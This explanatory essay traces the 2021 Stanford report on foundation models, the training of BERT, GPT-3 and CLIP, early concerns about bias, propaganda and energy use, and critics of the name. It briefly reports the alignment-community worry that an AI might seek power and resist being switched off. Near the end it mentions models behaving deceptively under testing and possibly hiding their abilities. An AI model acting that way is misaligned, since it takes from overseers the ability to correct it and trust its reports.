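# The 2021 "foundation models" report and how universities took up the risks of large AI models

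## What is a foundation model, and what worried researchers before August 2021?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on very broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of other tasks, called downstream tasks. The name dates from August 2021, when the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a new center at Stanford University, published a long report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The report defines these models as trained on "broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)". Self-supervision means that the training signal comes from the data themselves and not from labels that people add. The report's opening examples are BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018; GPT-3, a much larger language model that OpenAI presented in 2020; and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches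 images with text. The report acknowledges that the underlying techniques were decades old, but the size of the models and the number of things a single one could do were new.

### Training on hidden words

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It outputs probabilities for pieces of text. The first and most expensive stage of its training is called pretraining. Developers take existing text, hide part of it, have the network predict the hidden part, and adjust the parameters to make the right answer slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden part is the right answer.

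Bommasani and colleagues give the example of filling the gap in "I like ____ sprouts". A network can do this well only if its parameters capture something about English grammar and vegetables. The billions of words it trains on include encyclopedia articles, where a good guess takes facts, and novels, where it takes a sense of tone and plot. This is the usual explanation of why one model can serve many tasks. The model's parameters already contain much of what a question-answering system or a classifier needs, and a developer only has to adapt it. The explanation was loose in 2021, and Bommasani and colleagues say that nobody had a clear understanding of how these models worked or when they would fail.

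For example, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia. The software cut each text into tokens (words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and picked 15% of them at random. It replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, swapped 10% for random words and left 10% unchanged, since the marker would never appear when people later used the model. The network then had to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. In a second exercise, it received two sentences and had to judge whether one followed the other in the original text, which was true half the time.

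The pretrained model can fill gaps in text, which is of little use by itself. To turn it into a classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative, a developer adds one small layer and continues the training on labeled examples, which is called fine-tuning. BERT condenses a sentence into a vector *C* of *H* numbers, with *H* = 1,024 in the larger version. The new layer is a table of weights *W*, with one row for each of the *K* labels, and the probabilities of the labels are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where softmax converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, the new layer has 2,048 parameters, compared with 340 million from pretraining. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. On a standard sentiment test with about 67,000 labeled sentences, Devlin and colleagues reached 94.9% accuracy, where the best earlier system had 93.2%. On a test of whether one sentence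 follows logically from another, with only about 2,500 labeled examples, the score rose from 61.7% to 70.1%. Anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on a single Google AI chip.

Google soon put BERT into its search engine. Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*, reported the announcement on October 25, 2019. According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, BERT would improve the ranking of results for one in ten English-language searches in the United States. For the test query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", the older system ignored the word "to" and returned pages for US citizens going to Brazil. The version with BERT correctly treated the query as being about a Brazilian traveling to the United States. Google also acknowledged failures, such as a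 query about which state lies south of Nebraska, for which BERT's top answer was a community called South Nebraska.

### From word vectors to GPT-3

Before BERT, in the early 2010s, researchers used self-supervised training to give each word a fixed vector, or word embedding, so that words used in similar ways had similar vectors. The vector was the same in every sentence, even for a word with several meanings, like "bank". By 2018, systems such as ELMo produced vectors that depended on the surrounding words, which sharply cut the need for labeled data. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for working out who did what to whom in a sentence that needed 10 passes through its training data with ELMo and 486 without. BERT combined this kind of training with the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that runs efficiently on parallel hardware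 and so can be made very large.

Bommasani and colleagues identify BERT as the turning point, for social reasons more than technical ones. Before 2019, they write, self-supervised language modeling was a subfield of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Afterwards it became "more of a substrate of NLP", because using BERT had become the norm. Consistent with this, Bender and colleagues found that about 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT.

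OpenAI trained its GPT models on a simpler task, predicting the next word from the words before it, which also enables them to write. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and web pages collected by following links.

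Their main finding was that GPT-3 could adapt to a task without fine-tuning. They wrote a description of the task into the model's input, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text. They called this in-context learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and people now call the written input a prompt. On a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many, which beat the best fine-tuned systems working under the same closed-book conditions. It remained behind fine-tuned systems on other tests, including one made of real questions people had typed into Google, where it scored 29.9% against 36.6%.

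Brown and colleagues did not claim to know whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from pretraining. They also found that a bug in their filter had left some test questions in the training text. Retraining the model would have been too expensive, but by their own analysis the leak made little difference on most tests.

### Beyond text

The same method works on other kinds of data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet and trained CLIP to match each image with its caption. A batch of *N* images and *N* captions allows *N* × *N* pairings, of which only *N* are real. Training adjusts two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text, so that the vectors of real pairs point in similar directions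 and those of false pairs do not. With batches of 32,768, each step compares about a billion pairings. To classify photographs, a user types the category names, and CLIP gives each photograph the name whose vector is closest to its own. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, on the ImageNet test without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images on which ResNet-50 had trained.

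Bommasani and colleagues list similar methods for speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules. They also mention Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Because so much of this work went beyond text, they thought the name "language model" was too narrow.

### What people already feared

Anything developers build on such a model can inherit its faults as well as its skills, and researchers had begun to list those faults well before the Stanford report. Some of the first evidence on GPT-3 came from OpenAI, where Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, a male word was more likely to come next than a female one. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" also appeared near Islam in its output more often than near other religions. The researchers were less worried about deliberate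 misuse, because they had monitored forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation and found no successful use of language models. They expected interest to grow once the models became more reliable.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues went further and questioned whether anyone should be building ever larger models at all. They presented their paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in March 2021, when it was already famous because of a dispute at Google. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The published paper lists four authors, one under the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credits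 Margaret Mitchell and three more collaborators.

Much of Bender and colleagues' argument is about why even a huge collection of web text does not represent everybody. Internet access is uneven, and harassment drives some people off the large platforms. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. GPT-3's developers then filtered Common Crawl for pages that resembled that collection. Another widely used dataset dropped every page with a word from a list of about 400, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues argue that dominant viewpoints are more likely to survive each stage. A model trained on the result also keeps the attitudes of the time its text was collected, while social movements go on changing how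 people speak.

GPT-3's training data were not public, so Bender and colleagues had to infer the contents from GPT-2's sources. This weakens their evidence, but it is also an example of the problem they describe. They call the general problem documentation debt, which arises when nobody describes a dataset while building it and it becomes too large to describe afterward. They recommended paying for documentation from the start and collecting no more text than one can document.

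The most striking environmental figure that Bender and colleagues cite is an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, but it covers an automated search through many network designs. The same researchers estimated that one training run of the smaller BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Brown and colleagues had already argued that a large model spreads the energy used in training over many uses, and that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. Bender and colleagues reply that heavy use may eventually take more energy than training. Their stronger point is that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan bear the effects of a changing climate, while nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

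"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model learns only the form of language and has no intentions and no picture of its reader. Readers, it says, supply the missing meaning out of habit because they are used to text written by people. The paper describes the model as a system that stitches together word sequences by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". It therefore warns that an extremist group could fill a forum with fluent posts from invented recruits, and that readers may trust a fluent mistranslation. It cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In such cases, nobody is accountable for whether the text is true. This concern would remain even if the paper were wrong about understanding, because a model that understood its words would still not be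 accountable for them.

Other researchers doubted that the question of understanding was so settled. On October 14, 2020, people from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, under a rule that allowed them to report what was said but not who said it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarized the discussion the following February. Some participants thought that language models were bound to exploit superficial patterns. One replied that with enough data a model might learn cause and effect, much as economists do from natural experiments. Others thought it didn't matter whether a model understood language, and mentioned a man who had won a French Scrabble championship without speaking French. One participant called GPT-3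 "completely alien" and said it was "not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI", meaning a machine able to learn anything that a human can.

They agreed more readily that making models larger had produced remarkable results. One said that the steady growth of ability with scale felt like a law of physics. Several warned that OpenAI's lead might last only six to nine months, which left little time to set norms before others had similar models. Some expected automated propaganda to be far cheaper than propaganda written by people, while others thought that human labor might stay more cost-effective, and all agreed that someone should measure this. Someone suggested giving universities more computing power so that academics could do research to inform the release of such models.

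These were participants' opinions, not findings, and the useful result was a list of open questions. Participants asked why models improve so much with scale and where that improvement stops, what tests would show that a model is safe for a given use, and who should have access to it. They asked how academia could become able to build guardrails for industry and find the money for the computing this would take. Participants also asked how to steer models toward human values, which they called alignment. Their examples were modest, such as the fact that training treats every word alike, whereas people mind a wrong age much more than a wrong preposition.

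The alignment community was a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, company teams and online forums whose main concern was large-scale harm from advanced AI with the wrong goals. It included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, and readers of the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), had presented its case to a wider public. The community argued that designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system toward a measurable substitute, which a capable enough system may pursue in ways they would never accept. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so such a system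 might seek power and resist correction. In the worst case, humanity could permanently lose control or die out. Many in this community saw GPT-3 less as a danger in itself than as evidence that models might keep becoming more capable as they grew, and that there was less time to solve the problem than they had hoped.

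## How did the Stanford report come about, and what does it argue?

In March 2021, the month Bender and colleagues presented their paper on stochastic parrots, a group of students, faculty and researchers at Stanford began meeting informally to discuss foundation models. Some wanted to use the models in medicine or law, and others worked on ethics or economics. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the discussions exposed many gaps in members' understanding of how the technology worked, how companies developed it and how to think about its ethics. The existing literature covered only parts of this, so the group decided to write a fuller account.

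Percy Liang, an associate professor of computer science, started the project and set its overall framing. He and Rishi Bommasani, a PhD student, led the writing, and Drew Hudson made all the figures. The title page lists 114 authors, who divided the work into 26 sections, each with its own team. Six sections cover what the models can do, such as work with language, images and robots. Three cover applications in healthcare, law and education, eleven cover the technology, and six cover society. The authors left out finance, music, agriculture and the natural sciences, although they thought the models just as likely to affect those fields. They state that not every author holds every view in the report, so a claim in one section is best read as the view of that section's team.

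The authors describe much of the report as a survey of existing work. The introduction is mostly argument, and the chapters on society combine literature reviews with predictions. The report contains little new evidence. The two most substantial new figures in the society chapters are an estimate of when BERT offsets the energy used to train it and a count of jobs that involve writing, and both rely on data that others collected.

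The group posted the report on the preprint server arXiv on August 16, 2021. Most people now read the July 2022 revision, which includes a few additions, such as a reference to a 2022 essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author.

### The center and its workshop

Two days after the report appeared, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) announced the new center. According to HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the center brought together more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, who intended to build foundation models as well as study them. Companies had most of the engineers and computing power, and often did not release the data and code others needed to repeat their work. The center therefore planned to develop open tools for training and testing models, so that a wider range of people could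 criticize and improve them.

The center held a public workshop on August 23 and 24, and the organizers, Liang and Bommasani, invited people from companies as well as universities. The program (Stanford CRFM, 2021) includes talks by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Slav Petrov of Google, and Margaret Mitchell, who collaborated on the stochastic parrots paper and whose talk was titled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". It also includes a panel with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The organizers asked participants who should be responsible for the harm when an application fails, how to distribute the benefits when a few organizations control the models, and how to do sound science on models too large for comprehensive experiments.

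*Stanford's Workshop on Foundation Models* (Schaeffer, 2021) describes the points that one listener liked most. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that when a technology becomes easier to use, many people adopt it and often use it in ways its makers did not intend. Petrov argued that larger models would not solve some of the problems that matter most in products, such as controlling what a system does and getting it to justify its decisions, because these problems do not depend on scale.

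Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician who sat on one of the panels, responded that October with *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He agreed with the Stanford group that the two most important themes were emergence and homogenization. His main criticism was that the group had not followed these themes to their logical conclusions.

### From scale to risk

The report's introduction centers on two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues call a behavior emergent if a system acquires it in training without anyone explicitly building it in, and they use homogenization to mean that more and more applications rely on the same methods or models. They describe the previous 30 years of AI as three steps, with both increasing at each step.

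Before machine learning spread in the 1990s, programmers had to specify how a system should do its task. With machine learning, an algorithm works this out from examples, and one generic algorithm can serve many applications. But experts still had to write rules that turned images and sentences into features the algorithm could use. Deep learning, which revived around 2010, made much of that work unnecessary. Neural networks found useful features in raw pixels, thanks to larger datasets, faster chips and what the report calls "greater audacity", and many applications could share one network design.

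The third step is the foundation model, which the report dates from the end of 2018. At this stage whole abilities emerged, and developers began to share the trained model itself. The report's main example of such an ability is GPT-3's in-context learning, which, according to the report, nobody had expected or specifically trained the model for. The report attributes the growth in scale to the Transformer, to chips whose speed and memory had increased tenfold in four years, and to huge amounts of data that needed no labels.

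This history is selective. The report covers the last part mainly through research on language, and it notes in a footnote that self-supervised learning had also been dominant in the early days of deep learning, before training on labeled data overtook it for about a decade. The events were therefore less orderly than the three steps suggest.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that larger models acquire abilities that nobody designed, and that these abilities make a single model useful for many tasks. Developers therefore adapt one of the few existing models instead of starting from nothing. By 2021, the researchers write, almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and its relatives. Any improvement to one of these models can help every system built on it, and fields with little data of their own, such as medicine and law, could gain a lot. But those systems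 also inherit any flaw in the model, and because nobody designed its abilities, nobody knows exactly what it can do or how it will fail. The researchers conclude that "aggressive homogenization" through these models is "risky business", and that reducing the risk is the central challenge in developing them further.

The report's concern is thousands of applications relying on a model that nobody understands. The argument depends on both the wide use and the poor understanding. Engineers share components all the time, and this is usually fine when they understand the components well. A poorly understood model would do less damage if it served only one application.

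*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says that all adapted models "blindly" inherit the foundation model's flaws, which seems too strong. A few pages later, it describes filters and rules that developers can add, and suggests that a model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable with enough precautions. How much of a flaw survives must depend on the flaw and the adaptation, and the introduction contains no measurements of this.

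Bommasani and colleagues also argue that companies should not settle these questions alone. A company has good reasons to make its models accurate and reliable, but little reason to build things for people who cannot pay, just as drug companies have little incentive to develop malaria treatments. It may also ignore costs that fall on others, such as lost jobs or pollution. The researchers want universities, which include many disciplines but had lost much of their access to this research, to help set professional norms while the technology is young. Their own university was founding a center for this purpose, so they had an interest in the conclusion, although that does not make it wrong.

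### Five stages, from data to users

Most people never meet a foundation model directly. They meet a search engine or a programming assistant that uses one. To show how a model comes to affect people, Bommasani and colleagues divide the process into five stages:

1. **Data creation.** People write emails and articles, take photographs or measure something, such as a genome. They usually do this for a purpose that has nothing to do with training a model.
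2. **Data curation.** Developers select and filter this material to make a dataset. Even the broadest collection of web pages involves choices about what to keep.
3. **Training.** Developers train the foundation model on the dataset. AI researchers pay most attention to this stage.
4. **Adaptation.** Developers turn the model into a working system. Besides further training, this can involve rules about what the system may output, a filter for toxic text, or a check of its answers against relevant documents.
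5. **Deployment.** An organization releases the system to users, often to a small share of them at first, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

A different organization may be responsible for each stage, and monitoring after release feeds back into the earlier ones. The report therefore argues that a question such as "is this model ethical?" has no single answer. For example, it opposes deploying a potentially harmful model trained on questionable data, but suggests that letting researchers study the model might still be valuable.

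This is why they separate research from deployment. Most of what the public knows about foundation models comes from research papers, demonstrations and leaderboards, but the models affect people directly through products. Companies run these products by their own private rules, often on private data. Many of the products are upgrades to something people already use, as when Google added BERT to its search engine. The authors recommend warning labels for research models that are unfit for release, and much stricter testing and auditing for models in products.

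This leaves a practical problem for the people who train the models, because they control only one stage and cannot foresee every use that others will find for their work. The report's advice is to "think ecosystem, act model", which means testing a model on a representative set of likely uses and publishing the results, as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics that engineers use in many different designs. The comparison is helpful, but it may make the task look easier than it is. An engineer who buys steel knows which properties matter for a bridge, whereas the report warns that automatic tests cannot capture harm without knowledge of the social setting. The method also depends on someone guessing correctly which uses are representative.

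### Bias in the model and harm to people

In the chapter on fairness, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic bias and extrinsic harm. An intrinsic bias is a property of the foundation model itself, and researchers can measure it before anyone builds on the model. For example, a model may associate a group with a stereotype, leave out a group that is missing from the training data, or treat one culture's perspective as the default. An extrinsic harm happens to a person who uses a particular application or is subject to its decisions.

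Speech recognition for speakers of African American English is a good example. Suppose a developer trains a speech model on recordings that include few such speakers. The model has an intrinsic bias, because it represents their speech poorly, but it has not yet harmed anyone. Other companies then adapt it. In a voice assistant, the bias keeps some people from using a convenient product, and in a tool for people with disabilities, it deprives them of help they need. If an employer uses the model to conduct job interviews, they may miss out on a job, and if a court uses it to transcribe proceedings, the record may be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues take these possible consequences from a 2020 paper by Koenecke and colleagues. They add that a single foundation model could cause all of them, which was a reasonable extrapolation but not something they had observed.

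The distinction matters because different people can fix different things. Only the provider can change the training data, while the company that builds the interview tool can test it on a range of speakers or decide not to sell it. Assigning responsibility requires tracing the harm back to its source. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" argues that this would take new technical research, because the link between training data and a model's biases was unclear. It suggests looking for regular patterns in how bias changes with model size, so that researchers could learn about large models from small ones.

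The chapter predicts that the foundation model will determine many of the harms, because adaptation changes it only lightly, but it does not compare harms from the model with harms from adaptation. It calls the existing methods for measuring or reducing intrinsic bias "brittle or ineffectual". People harmed by an application also had no established way to get redress, or even to get a complaint to the company that had trained the underlying model.

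### Misuse

In the misuse chapter, Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman discuss people who use a model as its makers intended, for example to write text, but do so to cause harm. They distinguish this from bias, which can cause harm without bad intentions, and from attacks that exploit a weakness in the model. They expected foundation models to make propaganda and harassment better, cheaper and easier to tailor to the victim.

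They draw mostly on evidence from earlier campaigns. One Russian influence operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. They argue that with a model, a few editors could correct machine-written articles at lower cost. A government would also have less need to hire native speakers in the target country, who might expose the operation. In 2016, Russian operators had to spend time adapting the same message about Syria for Black Lives Matter activists and for Texas secessionists. A model could do this for many more groups, or even for individuals. They agree with the participants in the 2020 meeting on GPT-3 who expected automated propaganda to be cheaper, but the chapter includes no cost measurements.

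The chapter also covers defense. Investigators often catch fake accounts by searching for profile photos or passages of text that the operators copied, but this method fails if a model generated them. The authors thought foundation models might be good at detecting machine-made material as well as producing it. But they warned that any detector will sometimes flag honest writing, and that detection could become an arms race in which anyone rich enough to train their own model would be harder to control.

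### The environment

Peter Henderson, Lauren Gillespie and Dan Jurafsky, who wrote the environment chapter for Bommasani and colleagues, propose a cost-benefit formula for deciding whether to deploy a model *M*:

*V*(*M*) = *S*(*M*) − *C*(*M*) − *E*(*M*) − *O*(*M*)

*S* is the net social and environmental benefit in dollars, *C* is the damage from the carbon emitted, *E* is the cost of energy and *O* covers other environmental effects, such as pollution from making chips. For *C*, they cite a US government estimate whose upper bound was $105 per metric ton of carbon dioxide. They acknowledge that estimates of many terms can differ by several orders of magnitude, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. Since the benefits may go to a company while the damage falls on people who will never use the model, they also recommend looking at how *V* is spread across the population.

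For BERT, they give a more concrete estimate of how much reuse would justify the energy used in pretraining, compared with training a new model from scratch for every task. If pretraining takes energy *P*, fine-tuning takes *f* per task and training from scratch takes *s* per task, then the foundation model uses less energy in total once the number of tasks exceeds *P*/(*s* − *f*). Using published figures for each quantity, they put the threshold at about 80 tasks, which is low for a model as popular as BERT. They call the example hypothetical, and it leaves out the energy for running the models afterward, which can be substantial when a system answers millions of requests.

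Location also makes a large difference to emissions. Developers can train models in a place with clean electricity, such as Québec, which relies on hydroelectric power, rather than one like Estonia, which relied heavily on shale oil. The report estimates that a slightly more efficient translation model, running at the scale of a commercial service, would save between 78 and 12,768 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent a day, depending on the electricity grid. Systems that have to answer users quickly are harder to move. The report advises against relying on carbon offsets, because some tree-planting schemes reduce the carbon in forest soil and may do more harm than good.

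### Law and economics

The law chapter, which covers only US law in detail, mainly lists questions that courts had not settled. It was unclear when a developer may collect web pages against a site's terms of service, and whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which depends partly on whether courts consider the training "transformative". Some privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their data, but it was unclear whether a developer must also remove that data from a trained model. If a system injured someone, a court would have to divide liability among the user, the company that built the application and the company that trained the model. Courts had also not decided whether free-speech protections cover machine-written text, and existing copyright law did not recognize a program as an author.

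According to the chapter, the law could get in the way of fairness. Some techniques for reducing bias require a developer to take race or gender into account, which might be illegal under the courts' traditional view of discrimination.

In the economics chapter, Zanele Munyikwa, Mina Lee and Erik Brynjolfsson compare foundation models to the steam engine and electricity. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. The three found that about 13% of occupations in a US government database had a primary task related to writing, and that these occupations' combined annual wages were over $675 billion. This total measures how much work the models might affect. It includes the full salaries of people who write for only part of the day, and it does not show whether a model would replace them, help them or make little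 difference.

The report's economics chapter leaves open whether foundation models would mainly replace workers or create new work for them. A technology that does a worker's tasks tends to lower wages and employment, while one that creates new tasks tends to raise demand for labor, as the airplane did by creating the job of airline pilot. The authors expected foundation models to help people with creative work more than replace them, because the models of the time were still poor at open-ended writing without supervision. They were more worried that if a few companies control the models and the data, power and income may become concentrated, leaving everyone else with fewer opportunities, which Brynjolfsson calls the "Turing Trap". Volunteer groups were building open models, but the authors expected a large gap to remain between these and the companies' private models.

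## Why was the name disputed, and did it last?

In October 2021, Bommasani and Liang answered critics of the name in *Reflections on Foundation Models* and explained how the Stanford group had chosen it. Several well-known researchers had already objected in public. Some thought the name gave the models too much credit, and others worried that it would affect what people studied and which earlier criticisms they remembered.

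### Choosing the word

The group first considered existing terms. "Large language model" left out CLIP and models of proteins and molecules. "Self-supervised model" described only one feature of training, and "pretrained model" suggested to them that everything important happened after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues add that such technical terms would not convey to outsiders how much these models had changed research and products. "General-purpose model" did not convey that the model was unfinished and that developers still had to adapt it. "Task-agnostic model" described the training but not what people would build afterward.

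They then made up names of their own, including "platform model", "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", after the biological term for cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue. The debate lasted several weeks and included a tournament of the names, in which everyone in the center gave an opinion. "Foundation model" won, although Bommasani and Liang admit that it was not everyone's favorite even inside the center.

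The group liked the word "foundation" for two reasons. Builders lay a foundation first, and it is no use until someone builds on it, which is how the group saw these models. A bad foundation also endangers everything above it, and the group hoped the word would remind developers to take care. That hope is not part of the definition, so a model from a careless developer is still a foundation model. Liang openly called the existing models "shaky foundations", according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, published the week after the workshop.

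This is also why the group avoided "foundational model", which many people found more natural. To Bommasani and Liang, "foundational" implied that the models supply fundamental principles. They point out that people talk about shaky foundations but don't call something shaky and foundational. They also write that they do not believe the models alone are the foundation of AI. The distinction is real but slight, and it did not satisfy the critics.

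The idea that the models are unfinished fits BERT better than GPT-3, which could translate or answer questions as soon as someone typed a request. The Stanford definition still covers GPT-3 because it counts writing a prompt as adaptation, but then "unfinished" means little more than that someone has to prompt the model.

### Castles in the air

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, he accepted the basic method, which his own group had used in 2014 when it trained a network on one large collection of images and then fine-tuned it to detect objects. He objected to the idea that language models could be a template for all AI research, though he acknowledged that the Stanford group may not have meant to go that far. He accepted the embodiment hypothesis, a common view in cognitive science that intelligence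 develops when an agent acts in an environment and senses the results. Babies learn to talk while also handling objects and dealing with other people, whereas a language model has only text. Malik thought such models were useful for narrow tasks, but that research which neglected physical and social experience was unlikely to produce AI with broad abilities.

Bommasani and Liang quote his list of what AI needs and agree that grounding matters, but reply that foundation models don't have to learn from text alone. Their examples include CLIP and MERLOT, which learns from YouTube videos with transcripts. Another, PIGLeT, connects a language model to a second network that models how physical objects behave.

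This answers a narrower objection than Malik's. A model that learns from videos has more information than one that learns from text, but it does not act, so it never learns what would have happened if it had pushed the cup. PIGLeT comes closest to what Malik asked for.

Developers have since extended the models beyond text, as the reply predicted, and models that process images and sound are now common. But much of the models' breadth came from language. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treated the ability to generate text or speech as a main sign that a model is general, because models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It wrote that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, reproduces this passage. The Commission's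 view is a regulator's judgment, not an experimental result, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models without a body would stay narrow. Malik's argument has held up better for robots. Companies that build foundation models for robots train them on recordings of robots and people moving, because a machine cannot learn to control an arm from text and pictures.

### What people can safely build on

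Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the models far too unreliable to deserve the name. Their article *Has AI found a new Foundation?* contrasts them with an operating system, which programmers can build a word processor or a game on because it stores and retrieves files almost perfectly every time.

GPT-3 and BERT offered nothing like this. One group tried GPT-3 as a medical adviser, and when a tester asked whether to commit suicide, it recommended doing so. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. They also cite the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who found that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". The models were bad at arithmetic and had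 no natural way to use a database, so they could not be trusted to convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, which Apple's Siri does by looking up the rate and multiplying.

Marcus and Davis list seven things that a general intelligence would need:

1. It should keep track of the current state of the world and its history, such as what is in the house where a robot works.
2. It should have a lot of knowledge that it can reuse. If most people in Warsaw speak Polish, someone planning a visit might want to learn a little.
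3. It should work out how things relate to each other as well as recognize them. Someone who watches a video of the juice story should realize that the juices have mixed and that the drinker is no longer thirsty.
4. It should understand a phrase from its parts, which linguists call compositionality. A woman who went up a mountain and came down with a diamond presumably now has a diamond.
5. It should have common sense about time, space, causes and other minds.
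6. It should reason from what it knows. If a mixture of juices is not toxic, drinking it is unlikely to kill anyone.
7. It should represent human values and reason about them, so that a medical chatbot does not recommend suicide.

Other researchers had similar doubts. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causal reasoning, asked on Twitter what scientific principle would let these models overcome the known limits of data-driven methods. For example, observations alone cannot settle some questions about cause and effect. In a discussion that AIhub (2021) published, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University said that if these were our foundations, they were "foundations of sand", because the models only imitate common sense statistically. Carles Sierra of the Spanish National Research Council said that engineers need predictable parts and that nobody understood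 the models' emergent properties well enough to build on them. But Dietterich also thought that the Stanford group had given a pretty good rationale for the term. Holger Hoos of Leiden University noted that companies were already building products on the models, so in one sense they were foundations, good or bad.

Bommasani and Liang agree that the models are shaky foundations and suggest combining them with other methods, including the causal networks that Pearl pioneered. Such a network has a clear structure, but drawing conclusions from it can take a lot of computation, and a foundation model could speed this up by proposing likely answers. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and assign the fast part to the foundation model. They do not discuss the seven requirements one by one.

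Liang conceded more in a 2022 interview with his Stanford colleague Chris Potts on the CS224U Podcast. He said that current models "will never be correct by construction", because their behavior emerges from data and nobody constructs it. He also rejected the excuse that people make mistakes too. He wanted AI to meet the standard of ordinary computers, which is close to the standard Marcus and Davis had set.

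Most of Marcus and Davis's examples are out of date. A current chatbot has no trouble with the robin or the juice. It can answer the rupee question by looking up the exchange rate and writing a short program to do the multiplication. This last improvement partly supports their argument, since developers achieved it by connecting the model to the kinds of tools that Marcus and Davis said it lacked. Adams and colleagues point out that products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine the model with other software, including safety filters and routers that choose which model should answer. Marcus and Davis also said that the models had had only a modest practical effect outside a few uses such as translation and web search. This was a fair description of 2021 but soon became outdated.

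Marcus and Davis saw no good reason beyond hope to expect these systems to reason or use new information reliably, and they underestimated how far the models would improve. Their argument about trust is harder to dismiss. Adams and colleagues write that lawmakers have fallen back on measuring how much computation went into a model partly because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain an advanced ability. Adams and colleagues also mention reports of models that behaved deceptively when researchers tested them, and the worry that more sophisticated models could hide what they can do, a concern people don't have about operating systems.

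### Inevitability

In a tweet that Marcus and Davis quote, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant PR stunt because "It presupposes them as inevitable to any future in AI". Emily Bender, the linguist who had co-written the stochastic parrots paper, had a similar complaint about the workshop. Tech Brew quotes her asking whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the organizers' questions, and whether industry would listen if academics and governments gave that answer.

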